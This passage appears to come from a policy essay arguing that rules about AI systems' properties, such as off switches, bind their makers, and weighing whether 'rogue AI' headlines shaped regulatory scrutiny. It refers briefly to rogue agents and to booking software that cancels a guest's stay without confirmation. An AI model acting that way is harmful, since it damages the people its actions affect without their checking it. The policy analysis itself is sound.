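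Months of "rogue" headlines came before this burst of proposals, the FTC's investigation and the Senate hearing on rogue AI. Under the simplest version of the fifth premise, those headlines should have turned officials' attention away from companies. This sequence does not show that the headlines caused the scrutiny, because the break-ins themselves were alarming and the coalition's letter also cited several whistleblowers. The word and the events arrived together, so their effects are very hard to separate. Officials might also have been tougher on companies if reporters had used plainer language, although there is no evidence of this in the record.

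### Rules about systems also bind their makers

A rule about a product's properties usually binds its maker. For example, manufacturers have to meet limits on lead in baby food. Similarly, an off switch is a feature of an AI system, but only a company can install one. Nearly everything in the Ban Act works this way. The main exception is the new agency's task of supervising the destruction of any superintelligence, though this would still require entering someone's data centre.

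This reply shows that attention to a system's character does not always let its maker escape accountability. A narrower worry remains about organisations whose systems are too ordinary to attract attention. The hotel's booking software is not superintelligent and does not automate AI research. The hotel is not a large developer and has signed no accord. None of the five measures would require the hotel to ask a guest to confirm before cancelling her stay. The SAFE AI Act might give her a claim if the software ran on an advanced model and a court counted her as a third party, but her claim would be against the developer, not the hotel that let the system cancel bookings unchecked.

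Talk of rogue AI probably didn't cause that omission. Cappelletti notes that Congress had done little to restrain the AI industry before the Ban Act appeared, so there is no sign that a law for hotel guests was coming. States have also continued to regulate ordinary uses of AI. Colorado's law on automated decisions dates from the same year as the rogue agents.
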